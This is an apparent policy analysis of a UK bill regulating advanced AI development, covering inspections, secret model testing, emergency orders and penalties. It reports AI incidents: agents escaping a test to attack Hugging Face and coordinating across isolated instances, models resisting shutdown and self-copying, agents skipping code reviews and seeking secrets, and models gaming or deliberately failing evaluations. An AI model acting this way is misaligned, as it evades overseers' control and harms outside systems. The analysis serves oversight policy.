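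A pacing rule might, for example, limit agents to a fifth of a company's compute until evaluators had checked the previous three months' work. Officials could change the fraction as they learned more, and they would not have to prove that nobody had approved a particular experiment. Evaluators inside the company could see plans and approvals as researchers made them, which would be far better than reconstructing them later. But the rule would depend on honest measurement, and companies would have an incentive to classify agents' work as human work. Amodei's proposals are more credible because they would also restrain his own company, though a leading company may welcome a rule that also holds back its rivals.

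Burnham's position is closer to pacing than to prohibition. Associated Press (2026) reports that he told MPs Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek human control "at every level" of AI development. He hopes for an agreement, the Manchester Compact, at the summit in November 2027. AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The United States may be hard to persuade, since President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails and his government's counterpart to AISI has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

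Licensing automated research would fill the largest gap in clause 14, because companies would have to tell the regulator what they planned to do before they did it. Under a ban, they have a strong incentive to claim that somebody approved each stage. But a regulator that grants a licence has to decide which conditions make the work safe enough, and AISI's letter suggests that nobody can yet do so for substantially more capable systems. This is a good reason to withhold licences from the largest projects, but a much weaker reason to prosecute a student with one chip, whose work a regulator could allow without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

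## Powers to demand information, inspect and test

Whether Parliament banned automated AI research or licensed it, officials would have to find out what each laboratory was doing. They could require regular reports, demand specific documents, enter and inspect premises, or test an AI system themselves.

Laboratories submit regular reports whether or not anyone suspects them, so the reports can alert officials to a laboratory they had never thought about. If the laboratory with 10,000 rented chips doubled that number in three months, its reports would show the increase. But the reports contain only the information requested on the form, so they might not reveal that the laboratory was using a model to develop its successor.

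An official who demands documents can ask new questions, such as who approved the training method used in March and what the plan contained. Staff wrote most of these documents before they knew an official would read them, which makes them more reliable than later explanations. However, the company chooses what to send, and an official cannot easily ask for a document that nobody has mentioned.

An inspector on site can count unlisted machines, examine the software that assigns jobs to chips, and ask the person who approved a plan to explain it, since someone who cannot explain a plan probably did not review it. But an inspection may not show what the model can do. The laboratory may not know about a skill that arose in training, and may have no document that records it. Only a test can reveal such a skill, though a test does not show who chose the training methods or why.

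Officials would normally begin with the cheapest and least intrusive method. The bill makes this hard because it contains no general power to demand documents by letter. The Home Secretary can ask a designated supplier of compute for its customer register, but only an inspector carrying out an inspection can demand other documents. An official with a single question about a training run would have to authorise an inspection or hope that the company answered voluntarily.

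### Who can face an inspection

Clause 25 calls the visit a "challenge inspection", a name ControlAI probably borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Home Secretary may authorise one to find out whether a person has complied, or is likely to comply, with the law. She can base it on the person's duties or on suspicion of an offence.

An inspection based on duties requires no suspicion. Designated compute suppliers can be inspected on this basis because they must keep registers and file returns. The draft also allows this for anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but clause 13 sets precautions, not monitoring obligations. A court might conclude that nobody has such obligations until the Home Secretary creates some in regulations. She could do so by requiring developers to test for the abilities that clause 13 tells them to identify and manage. Alternatively, the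 court might treat all the precautions as monitoring obligations. An inspector could then visit even the maker of a spam filter without suspecting anything, because clause 13 applies to anyone who develops an AI system.

An inspection based on suspicion requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence under clause 7 (developing an ASI system) or clause 14 (pursuing an accelerant). Ignoring the clause 13 precautions is also an offence, but it does not count for this purpose. If the court read "monitoring obligations" narrowly, a Home Secretary with good evidence that a developer had never filtered its data could not send an inspector for that reason alone. She might still be able to send one by alleging recklessness under clause 7, because the bill treats a breach of the precautions as evidence of recklessness.

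The list also omits the clause 9 offence of deploying or operating an ASI system. A bank that ran a foreign-built system in London could commit that offence without developing anything. Inspectors might have no ground to enter, even though this would be among the most urgent cases the bill covers. Adding clauses 9 and 13 to the list would close both gaps. If ControlAI also wants routine inspections of the leading developers, the bill could let the Home Secretary designate those developers, as it does with suppliers of compute.

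### What an inspector may do

An inspector may enter business premises at a reasonable time after showing proof of authority. The draft requires no warning or warrant, but it excludes private homes. Clause 25 therefore does not cover a student who runs a research agent overnight in a bedroom, though the police could still apply for a search warrant under ordinary law. Once inside, the inspector may examine equipment, systems, data and records, take copies, and require explanations.

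The building may contain little of interest, since an AI company's staff work on laptops and its models run in data centres elsewhere. The more valuable power lets an inspector require access to "any AI system, including its interfaces, tools and technical functionality". An evaluator may want to switch off a model's safeguards, which is not possible through an ordinary chat window. They may also want to examine the model's internal calculations, which can contain signs that it recognises a test, or to train it further for a few days to see whether a hidden skill emerges. Clause 25 lets the inspector "operate, test and interact with" a system but does not mention modifying or training one, so a company could argue that it need not allow either.

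Clause 28 requires the company to provide whatever facilities and assistance the inspector reasonably needs. For a large model, that means engineers and many chips. A thorough evaluation, with many runs of a test as long as Zero Energy, could occupy the company's equipment for days or weeks. The draft puts no limit on how long an inspection may last.

Clause 37 lets officials use the information only for their functions under the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it, so they could not pass evidence of tax fraud to the tax authorities. Inspectors must also "have regard" to minimising disruption and to protecting national security and legally privileged material. That list does not include trade secrets, although a laboratory's methods are often its most valuable property.

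### Why a company may not watch the test

An inspector may order the company not to observe or record the evaluation, except where strictly necessary to provide technical help. The company must not keep or disclose the test's design, content or detailed results. The Home Secretary may disclose only general conclusions, in a form that does not reveal the methods.

A manufacturer that knows the test can cheat. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them, as American authorities revealed in 2015. An AI developer that knew a hacking test could likewise train its model to fail it. Even an honest company could spoil a test by accident if its servers kept the questions and it later trained its next model on those records.

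Secrecy creates serious problems for the company. It cannot repair a fault it does not know about, or point out evaluators' mistakes, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. It also cannot watch for danger, so it might not notice its model acting against real people, as agents did during one of AISI's tests. The exception for technical help might cover security monitoring, but the draft should make this explicit. It should also specify who pays if a model damages someone else's systems during an official test.

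Secrecy would be hard to enforce too. If the model runs on the company's own chips, its staff could record the inspector's questions without the inspector noticing. The inspector could copy the model to government computers, but that would give thieves a second place to steal it from. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, offer confidential computing, which aims to stop a machine's owner from reading the data it processes. This is promising, but it depends on secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack that hardware.

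The inspector also needs to know that the company has not substituted a weaker model. A hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, can help. Changing a single parameter of a model produces a different string, but nobody can work out the parameters from the string. The inspector can record the string on the day of the test and later check that the model serving customers, or doing research inside the company, produces the same one. Developers update their models often, so they would have to log each change.

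Clause 25 makes the secrecy orders optional, so an inspector could give the company its results on most tasks and withhold only the tasks that AISI wanted to reuse.

### Preserving evidence and punishing concealment

Clause 27 would let the Home Secretary issue preservation notices, ordering a person to retain information, data, systems or equipment that she reasonably considers "may be relevant" to her functions or to an investigation. This would partly make up for the lack of any duty to keep approval records and agents' logs. The test is low, and probably has to be, since a company can delete its logs in minutes. However, she would not have to give reasons, and the draft sets no maximum period.

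A notice can also forbid its recipient from modifying a system. A model changes at every step of its training, so an order not to modify it would stop the training unless the company could comply by keeping a copy. If a copy were not enough, the Home Secretary could use the order to halt a project without meeting the conditions for a suspension notice. The clause should let companies comply by keeping a complete copy wherever one would serve the purpose of the notice.

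Even keeping copies of a model needs some thought, because the cost depends on how often they are made. One copy of a model with a trillion parameters, including everything needed to resume training, might take up about 14 terabytes. Hourly copies for thirty days would fill about 10,000 terabytes, and storing them at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $200,000 a month. Daily copies would cost less than $10,000 a month.

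Clause 19 sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for deliberately giving false information under clause 12 or 13, or deliberately destroying records that those clauses require. It usually does not cover evidence of automated research, so a laboratory that routinely wiped its agents' logs would probably commit no offence under it. It also does not cover a manager who lies to an inspector about who approved an experiment. Prosecutors would have to treat the lie as obstruction, which carries the same maximum sentence under clause 30.

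### Companies and employees who come forward

Insiders may be the best source of evidence under clause 14, because much depends on what people intended and understood. Clause 23 gives the Home Secretary six months after royal assent to create a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from reporting accidental results. For example, a developer might find that a routine training run had made its model much better at hacking. It could report this and expect protection if it had taken the measures the scheme required. Anyone who helped to expose another person's offence before coming under investigation would also face lower liability.

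The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the reporting scheme could follow up to three months later. In that gap, a developer could commit an offence that carries life imprisonment and have no scheme under which to report it. The Home Secretary could avoid this by making these regulations before the Act comes into force.

Clause 24 requires protections for whistle-blowers on the same timetable. They would get anonymous channels to law enforcement and the employment protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and retaliating against them would become a crime. They would also have immunity from prosecution if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. A junior engineer may be unable to prevent a breach, so the regulations would need to treat prompt reporting as a reasonable step.

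A more serious drafting flaw is that the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, while the offences of developing an ASI system and pursuing an accelerant are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, it would protect an engineer who had obstructed an inspector but not one who had worked on the prohibited research. A cautious lawyer would advise the second engineer to keep quiet. ControlAI almost certainly meant the immunity to cover the whole Act.

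### Ofcom, chemical weapons and the European Commission

| Method | The bill | Online Safety Act 2023 | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | From designated compute suppliers | From certain large online services | From companies that handle listed chemicals | Notification of the largest models, and reports of serious incidents |
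| Written demands | For customer registers only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry to premises | Yes, without warning | Yes, usually with notice or a warrant | Yes, by international inspectors | No |
| Testing | By an inspector, in secret if ordered | By the company, while Ofcom watches | Of chemical samples | By the Commission or its experts |

The Online Safety Act makes Ofcom responsible for the safety of social media and search services. Ofcom can send a company a notice requiring any information it needs for that work, including information the company has to generate. It can also make the company name a senior manager responsible for the reply, who may be prosecuted if the company fails to comply. The bill could copy these notices almost unchanged, which would give the Home Secretary the power she lacks to demand information in writing.

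Ofcom can also watch remotely while a company runs a test. For instance, it could specify a set of invented posts and observe which ones a recommendation system shows to a child's account. The company sees the test, but this is acceptable because Ofcom can easily invent new posts. A test like Zero Energy takes months to replace, so AISI has more reason to keep it secret.

The Chemical Weapons Act puts the international ban on chemical weapons into British law. Companies that handle listed chemicals in large enough quantities must report on them, and international inspectors visit some of their sites with British escorts. Under the convention behind the Act, a member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another government is a serious diplomatic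 step. A Home Secretary who sent inspectors to a company in London would not face that diplomatic obstacle.

Unlike the bill, which mainly protects the inspectors' secrets from the site, the convention protects the site's secrets from the inspectors. Under "managed access", the site's staff may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as they make every reasonable effort to show by other means that they are complying. Inspectors can also set their instruments to identify only the chemicals the convention covers, so they do not learn what else a factory makes. This approach would be hard to copy for AI, because an AI inspector needs to see the computers and nobody has a list of dangerous patterns that an instrument could look for inside a model.

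The European Union's AI Act is the closest comparison. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request documents and other information. It can evaluate a model if those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a software interface or its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

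The Commission therefore usually starts with documents, whereas clause 25 would let the Home Secretary go straight to testing. Requiring her to ask for documents first, except in an emergency, would spare companies some disruption. However, these rules do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices. Its powers are also weaker over models that never reach the European market, such as those a developer keeps for its own research.

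### The government's clause on AI companies

The government opposed Sobel's bill, but in October it sought a narrower power over AI companies for itself by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill concerns the security of the computer systems behind "essential activities", according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

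Members of the Lords had already proposed amendments to that bill concerning AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes one by Baroness Kidron to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers chatbots and large language models. Another amendment paper from UK Parliament shows that Lord Clement-Jones proposed a clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Lord Tarassenko also wanted to give AISI statutory powers, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links his amendments to the attack on Hugging Face. AISI tests models before release only with the companies' agreement. In August ministers had left open the possibility of putting these tests on a statutory footing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

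On 12 October ministers announced that they would explore stronger protection against "loss of control", in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. They also promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to look at how organisations could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also feared that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of those incidents.

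The government tabled its clause a week later, on 19 October. The clause was meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation and consult industry.

Critics describe the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, claims it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause is too weak. He writes that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

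Both could be right, because a power can let officials demand many things but only in limited circumstances. If Miller describes the trigger correctly, officials could not use the power until something had gone wrong. It would then be useful for learning from accidents but a poor substitute for the bill, which is meant to allow action before the first serious one.

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a British hospital's network, the government's clause would probably let officials find out how the developer had lost control. The bill would help much less, because the developer worked abroad. If a London laboratory handed most of its research to AI agents and nothing went wrong, the bill would allow an inspection, but the government's clause apparently would not.

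The trigger would also miss some incidents. ITPro described a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-fuelled", but if criminals directed the AI throughout, nobody lost control of it. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. A court might well treat a complete lack of supervision as a loss of control, but a careless company could argue otherwise.

Miller is also worried about near misses. His company, HelmGuard, found that its own AI agents had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Miller writes that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not require a company to report such incidents. He works in AI monitoring and has a commercial interest in stricter duties, but he is right that near misses can give warning before anyone is harmed.

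Smith's main complaint is that MPs had too little opportunity to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. It was one of many late changes; Mondaq counts 64 government amendments. MPs did get another opportunity when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026), but that debate lends Smith some support. Miller reports that when the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

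Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to the best models, which defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures are a reasonable warning about regulation in general, but they are weak evidence about this clause, which did not exist when the delays happened.

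The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law on 1 December, when ITPro called it "upcoming". It has government support and has almost completed its passage, so ministers are far more likely to get this power than the powers in Sobel's bill.

### Reach beyond the United Kingdom

Under clause 38, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly abroad. The clause does cover people who direct or materially influence British activities from elsewhere, so a Californian executive who sets the goals of a research team in London could commit an offence. A developer that does all its work in California would not, even if it sold the model to British customers.

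Clause 38 limits offences and does not mention inspections, but British courts presume that Parliament does not intend to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the office could not use its statutory powers to make an American company with no business in Britain hand over documents held overseas. Clause 25 has no words that extend it abroad, so a similar company could probably ignore an inspector's demand. A British subsidiary could not, and if its staff could use a model on American servers, the inspector could probably require them to provide access to it.

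This makes the location of a company's staff very important. Smith writes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. That is broadly true of ownership, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where inspectors could visit it.

As part of a claim about the reach of the government's clause, Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a critical supplier. Under that bill as first introduced, a regulator had to designate such a supplier, and could do so only where disruption might have a significant impact on the economy or society. The developer of a model that helps to balance the electricity grid might qualify, but the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about gas bills would be unlikely to. Open-weight models are a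 harder case, because the developer may not know that the energy company has downloaded one and may have no records of how it behaved.

Giving a British regulator power over foreign companies does not ensure they will cooperate. The Online Safety Act covers services with links to the United Kingdom wherever their owners are. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court to challenge its authority. The leading AI developers have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does, including offices, staff and business customers.

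Stuart Harvey of the data company Datactic suggests using this leverage, telling ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. A company that refused would lose its British customers, though they would also lose access to its models. The threat would be weakest against a foreign laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own research, because it would have no British sales of that model at stake.

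## Powers to halt activity and to punish

Inspectors acting under clause 25 have no power to stop an activity they find alarming, but ControlAI's draft provides other ways to stop it. A standing ban makes an activity a crime for everyone from the day the law takes effect. A suspension notice, under clause 26, halts the work of one person who the Home Secretary believes has broken the law or is likely to. An emergency direction, under clause 29, can halt someone's work because their AI system has become dangerous, even if they have obeyed every rule.

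British employers have worked under a similar scheme for fifty years. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, inspectors can issue an improvement notice when they find a breach, or a prohibition notice when they see a risk of serious injury. A prohibition notice stops the work whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Ignoring one can lead to two years in prison, the same maximum that clause 30 sets for ignoring either of the Home Secretary's orders. But a factory inspector can usually see the danger, such as a saw without a guard, while the Home Secretary would have to judge from test scores and reports.

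### How the orders differ

| | Standing ban (clauses 7, 9 and 14) | Suspension notice (clause 26) | Emergency direction (clause 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Everyone | The person named | The system's developer or operator, if named |
| Trigger | Doing what the clause forbids | An actual or likely breach, and a material risk of contributing to an ASI system | A precursor skill at or near a level that poses a material risk to national security |
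| Standard | A criminal court must be sure | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Maximum length | Permanent | None | Six months |
| Renewal | Not needed | No rules | Any number of times, after a review and a statement to Parliament |
| Duty to give reasons | None before a prosecution | Grounds | Grounds, and the evidence or assessment behind them |
| Maximum prison sentence | Life | Two years | Two years |

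Reasonable belief is a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion that justifies an inspection, but a much lower one than the standard for a conviction. The Home Secretary could therefore lawfully stop a project even if no jury would convict anyone over it.

A suspension notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum, so she could choose ten years. She also does not have to consider whether a milder measure would work. Before giving an emergency direction, however, she must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, whether the direction is proportionate, how it affects the person's lawful activities and whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate.

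ControlAI presumably thought that people who have obeyed the law deserve more protection. But the recipient of a suspension notice may also have done nothing wrong, because the notice can rest on a belief that someone is "likely" to break the law. A Home Secretary with grounds for both orders would find the suspension notice easier to give and much easier to keep in force, though courts would still expect her to act reasonably. The simplest remedy is to give suspension notices the same six-month limit and list of considerations as the other order.

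Clause 26 also does not require the breach to have caused the risk. A cloud company that filed a return late would have contravened the Act, so she could suspend any of its activities that she reasonably believed might contribute to an ASI system. That could mean closing a data centre, which would be a disproportionate response to a late return.

The emergency direction has a different weakness, because it applies only to the precursor skills, and the four that the draft names do not include resisting shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, is quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as saying that advanced models have tried to resist shutdown in controlled tests by interfering with human oversight and trying to copy themselves to external servers. A direction might not cover a model that did this but was not especially good at hacking. The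 Home Secretary could add the skill with the approval of both Houses, but only before the emergency.

Neither order lets officials switch anything off themselves. If a company refused to comply, the government could prosecute it or ask a civil court for an injunction. Under clauses 10 and 15, a continuing offence under Part 2 or 3 counts as a new offence each day. Disobeying an order is an offence under Part 4, which has no such rule, so a company that defied an emergency direction for a month might have committed only one offence.

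### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Clause 7 creates two versions of the development offence. In the first, the defendant intentionally engages in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code is a defence, so a laboratory that had fully followed its own published safety policy could still be guilty.

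The second version covers recklessness. Since *R v G* (2003), English courts have generally treated defendants as reckless only if they were aware of a risk and unreasonably took it. In that case two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers behind a shop without realising that the building might burn. The House of Lords abandoned an older rule that judged defendants by what an ordinary adult would have realised.

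Clause 8 partly revives the older approach, because it covers someone who "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk and so may never have thought of it. It is fairer than the old rule, since the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge, expertise and resources. Still, British law rarely allows life imprisonment for failing to consider a risk. Gross negligence manslaughter carries a life sentence, but it applies only when someone has died.

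Clause 8 also contains two presumptions that help the prosecutor. If the defendant's work materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk. If the defendant also ignored a precaution under clause 13, and doing so was connected with the risk, this establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The prosecutor may therefore not have to explain how the work could have led to superintelligence.

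The court must consider any additional precautions the defendant took, except those meant to manage an ASI system rather than prevent one. A developer would therefore get no credit for even the best containment. This makes sense if Sobel is right that nobody can control such a system.

Clause 9, which forbids deploying or operating an ASI system, covers only intentional conduct. Courts usually presume that defendants must know the facts that make their conduct criminal, so a bank that ran a foreign system after ignoring warnings about it might escape liability. Adding recklessness to clause 9 would cover such a case. The clause also binds the Crown and has no exception for research, so AISI could not lawfully run an ASI system even to learn how to stop it.

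### A fine or life imprisonment for the same work

Suppose a security firm with twenty employees wants a model that finds weaknesses in its clients' networks. It downloads an open-weight model and rewards it in training each time it breaks into a practice network. The model's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, which an expert would call a meaningful increase, although the best commercial models still do far better.

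The firm has probably broken the clause 13 rule against rewarding a precursor skill, and the draft intends a fine for that breach. But the training also improved the skill, so clause 8 presumes a substantial risk. The breach of clause 13 is then enough to establish recklessness unless the firm produces evidence against it, and the firm's directors could face life imprisonment.

The prosecutor could also seek the same sentence by relying on clause 7, which counts any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating the development of an ASI system. The firm designed its training to produce such an improvement. The prosecutor would not need clause 8 or proof that the firm missed a precaution, and the firm could not defend itself by arguing that its model was years behind the leading ones.

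The same conduct could therefore lead to a fine or a life sentence, depending on which charge the prosecutor chose. A sensible prosecutor would choose the charge that carries a fine, and clause 17 requires a judge to consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation. But a lawyer advising the firm beforehand could not promise that the prosecutor would choose the lesser charge. Parliament could separate the offences by requiring prosecutors to prove, for the more serious charge, that the defendant knew the work would bring an ASI system closer.

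A developer that improved its model's programming and found that the model had also become better at hacking is in a stronger position. The developer did not design the work to improve a precursor skill, so the prosecutor would have to prove recklessness.

Clause 20 sets the fine for the lesser offence by referring to "section 13(7)", but in the May draft the developer's offence is in clause 13(9), and clause 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to review her precautionary assessment. Read literally, the bill attaches the developer's fine to the minister's duty and leaves the developer's offence without a penalty. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that courts can correct obvious drafting mistakes, but warned that penal legislation may call for a stricter reading. Clause 18 also cites a non-existent "section 14(1)", but this matters less because clause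 14 contains only one offence.

Clause 20 leaves the size of the fine to regulations under the negative procedure. MPs would vote on the bill without knowing whether a developer that failed to take a required precaution would face a fine of £10,000 or 10% of its turnover. Clause 21 makes suppliers that fail to keep or report compute records liable to a proportionate civil penalty, but it sets no maximum and does not name anyone to impose it.

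### Fines, forfeiture and destruction

A company that develops, deploys or operates an ASI system, or pursues an accelerant, faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Online Safety Act uses the same figures. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the main fine could reach £1 billion. Its average daily turnover is about £27.4 million, so the daily fine could reach £1.37 million, or £500 million over a year. For a start-up with a turnover of £2 million, a fine of £18 million would equal nine years' turnover. The calculation uses the turnover of the convicted "person", so a large group could face a smaller fine if its British research company has no customers and its only income is what its parent pays it. The bill should let the court count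 the whole group's turnover.

Forfeiture could cost more than the fine. On conviction for an offence under Part 2, the court must order the forfeiture of relevant model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data, code, research records and hardware, including every copy. It must then order their destruction unless they are needed as evidence or for an investigation. Destroying a dangerous model is reasonable, since a copy held by the government could be stolen. But the rule also covers "hardware, computing infrastructure", with no exception for equipment that belongs to someone else. If a laboratory had rented 10,000 chips from a cloud company, a literal reading would require the court to order their destruction.

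On another literal reading, forfeiture would often not apply. It covers items used in or produced by the development, testing or use "of an ASI system". In the most likely prosecutions, the defendant would only have facilitated work towards a system that nobody had yet built. A court might hold that the security firm's model was not produced by the development of an ASI system, and leave it with the firm. In any case, the model could be destroyed only after a conviction, perhaps years later. Until then, the Home Secretary would have to rely on her orders. A British court also could not erase copies held abroad.

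### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

The attack on Hugging Face shows how those orders would work in an emergency. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

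Suppose the bill had been in force, the Home Secretary had specified the four skills, and OpenAI had run the same test on chips rented in a British data centre.

| Date in 2026 | What officials could have known | Order available |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 July | Earlier test results, if OpenAI or AISI shared them | Emergency direction to OpenAI, on general evidence about its models |
| 11–13 July | Perhaps that an attack was under way | None in practice, because nobody could name the operator |
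| 16 July | That someone had broken into Hugging Face | Still none, unless the traffic led to OpenAI |
| 20 July | That OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, if OpenAI reported it | Emergency direction |
| Late July | OpenAI's public account | Emergency direction on strong evidence, and possibly a suspension notice |
| 26 August | Detailed findings about the agents' behaviour | A narrower direction, and perhaps a prosecution |

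An order before 11 July would have been most useful. Clause 29 lets the Home Secretary require a company to "modify" an activity, so she could have told OpenAI to run its hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet. But the bill does not require anyone to tell her about such a test, and general evidence that models were getting better at hacking would have applied to several companies.

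During the attack, she would not have known who to send a direction to. Investigators might have traced the traffic to a building before they knew which customer was responsible, but it is unclear whether she could have ordered the building's owner to disconnect it. Clause 29 does not cover a company that only rents out chips, because it does not develop the AI system or, in the ordinary sense, operate it. Clause 26 would cover the company only if it had broken the law or was likely to. If the owner was a regulated provider, she could have demanded its customer register and then sent a direction to OpenAI. In practice, most owners would willingly disconnect a customer that was attacking someone else.

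The emergency direction would have suited the situation well from 20 July, because OpenAI's models had shown that they could gain unauthorised access to real systems. The Home Secretary would not have needed to prove that OpenAI had broken any rule. A direction given that day could have lasted until January 2027 without renewal.

The suspension notice is poorly suited to this case, because the bill has no offence of losing control of a model, and testing a skill is not the same as improving it. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. To issue a notice, the Home Secretary would have needed evidence of something else, such as training that rewarded hacking, and would have had to believe that continuing the work might contribute to an ASI system.

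The delay mattered more than the choice of order, because the attack had been over for a week by 20 July. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. That is longer than the nine days from the start of the attack to 20 July, so the office may have counted from an earlier step in the agents' escape.

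Notification was even slower in Australia, where an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files through a government health insurance website in June. Global News reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later, by emailing a department's generic address. A Home Secretary who learned of a breach that late could only order changes to later tests. The bill encourages companies to report their own accidents, but a duty to report them within 24 hours would have helped more on 20 July than a wider power to give orders.

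Officials would also need to know who was running the test. An outside evaluation company provided the test environments in which Anthropic's three breaches occurred, and Mondaq reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models with internet access. An order to Anthropic alone might therefore not have changed the faulty settings.

### Data centres, pauses and markets

Another ControlAI proposal would not depend on finding the operator. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Alex Sobel proposed with the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. A minister could direct the shutdown of data centres in the United Kingdom as a last resort in an AI security or operational emergency. In the Hugging Face case, a minister with this power could have acted once investigators had traced the attack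 to a building, even if nobody knew who was responsible.

Closing a data centre may also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payment system. An emergency direction can name one customer's AI system and leave the rest running. Extending clause 29 to companies that host AI systems would be better, because the Home Secretary could then order them to isolate a particular customer's machines and close the whole building only if that failed.

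Switching off a British data centre stops whatever is running there, regardless of what other countries have agreed. Agents that had already copied themselves to servers in another country would continue, and Britain would need that country's help to stop them. Mondaq therefore overstated the need for international cooperation when, after the government rejected the idea of a kill switch, it argued that one could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

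A bipartisan American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down, suspend or slow advanced models that pose an unacceptable risk (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also require companies to maintain the technical ability to do this and to report serious incidents. The UK bill imposes neither duty. An order to stop is of little use if the company does not know where all its agents are, and OpenAI apparently did not know this in July. However, the American bill would apply only to companies generating at least $500 million a year, so it would not cover a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

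The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would stop much more. During the pause it imposes, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered advanced system, or deploy one that was not already available, according to The Standard. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

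This pause is a standing ban that ends when a condition is met, so officials would not need evidence against any particular model. It would treat competitors alike, whereas an emergency direction could stop one company while its rivals continued. But it would stop projects that nobody had reason to fear, and it has no fixed end date. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

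The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' 23 September announcement, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, referred to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Models already on sale could arguably have met the earlier definition, but that would be harder to argue under the later one.

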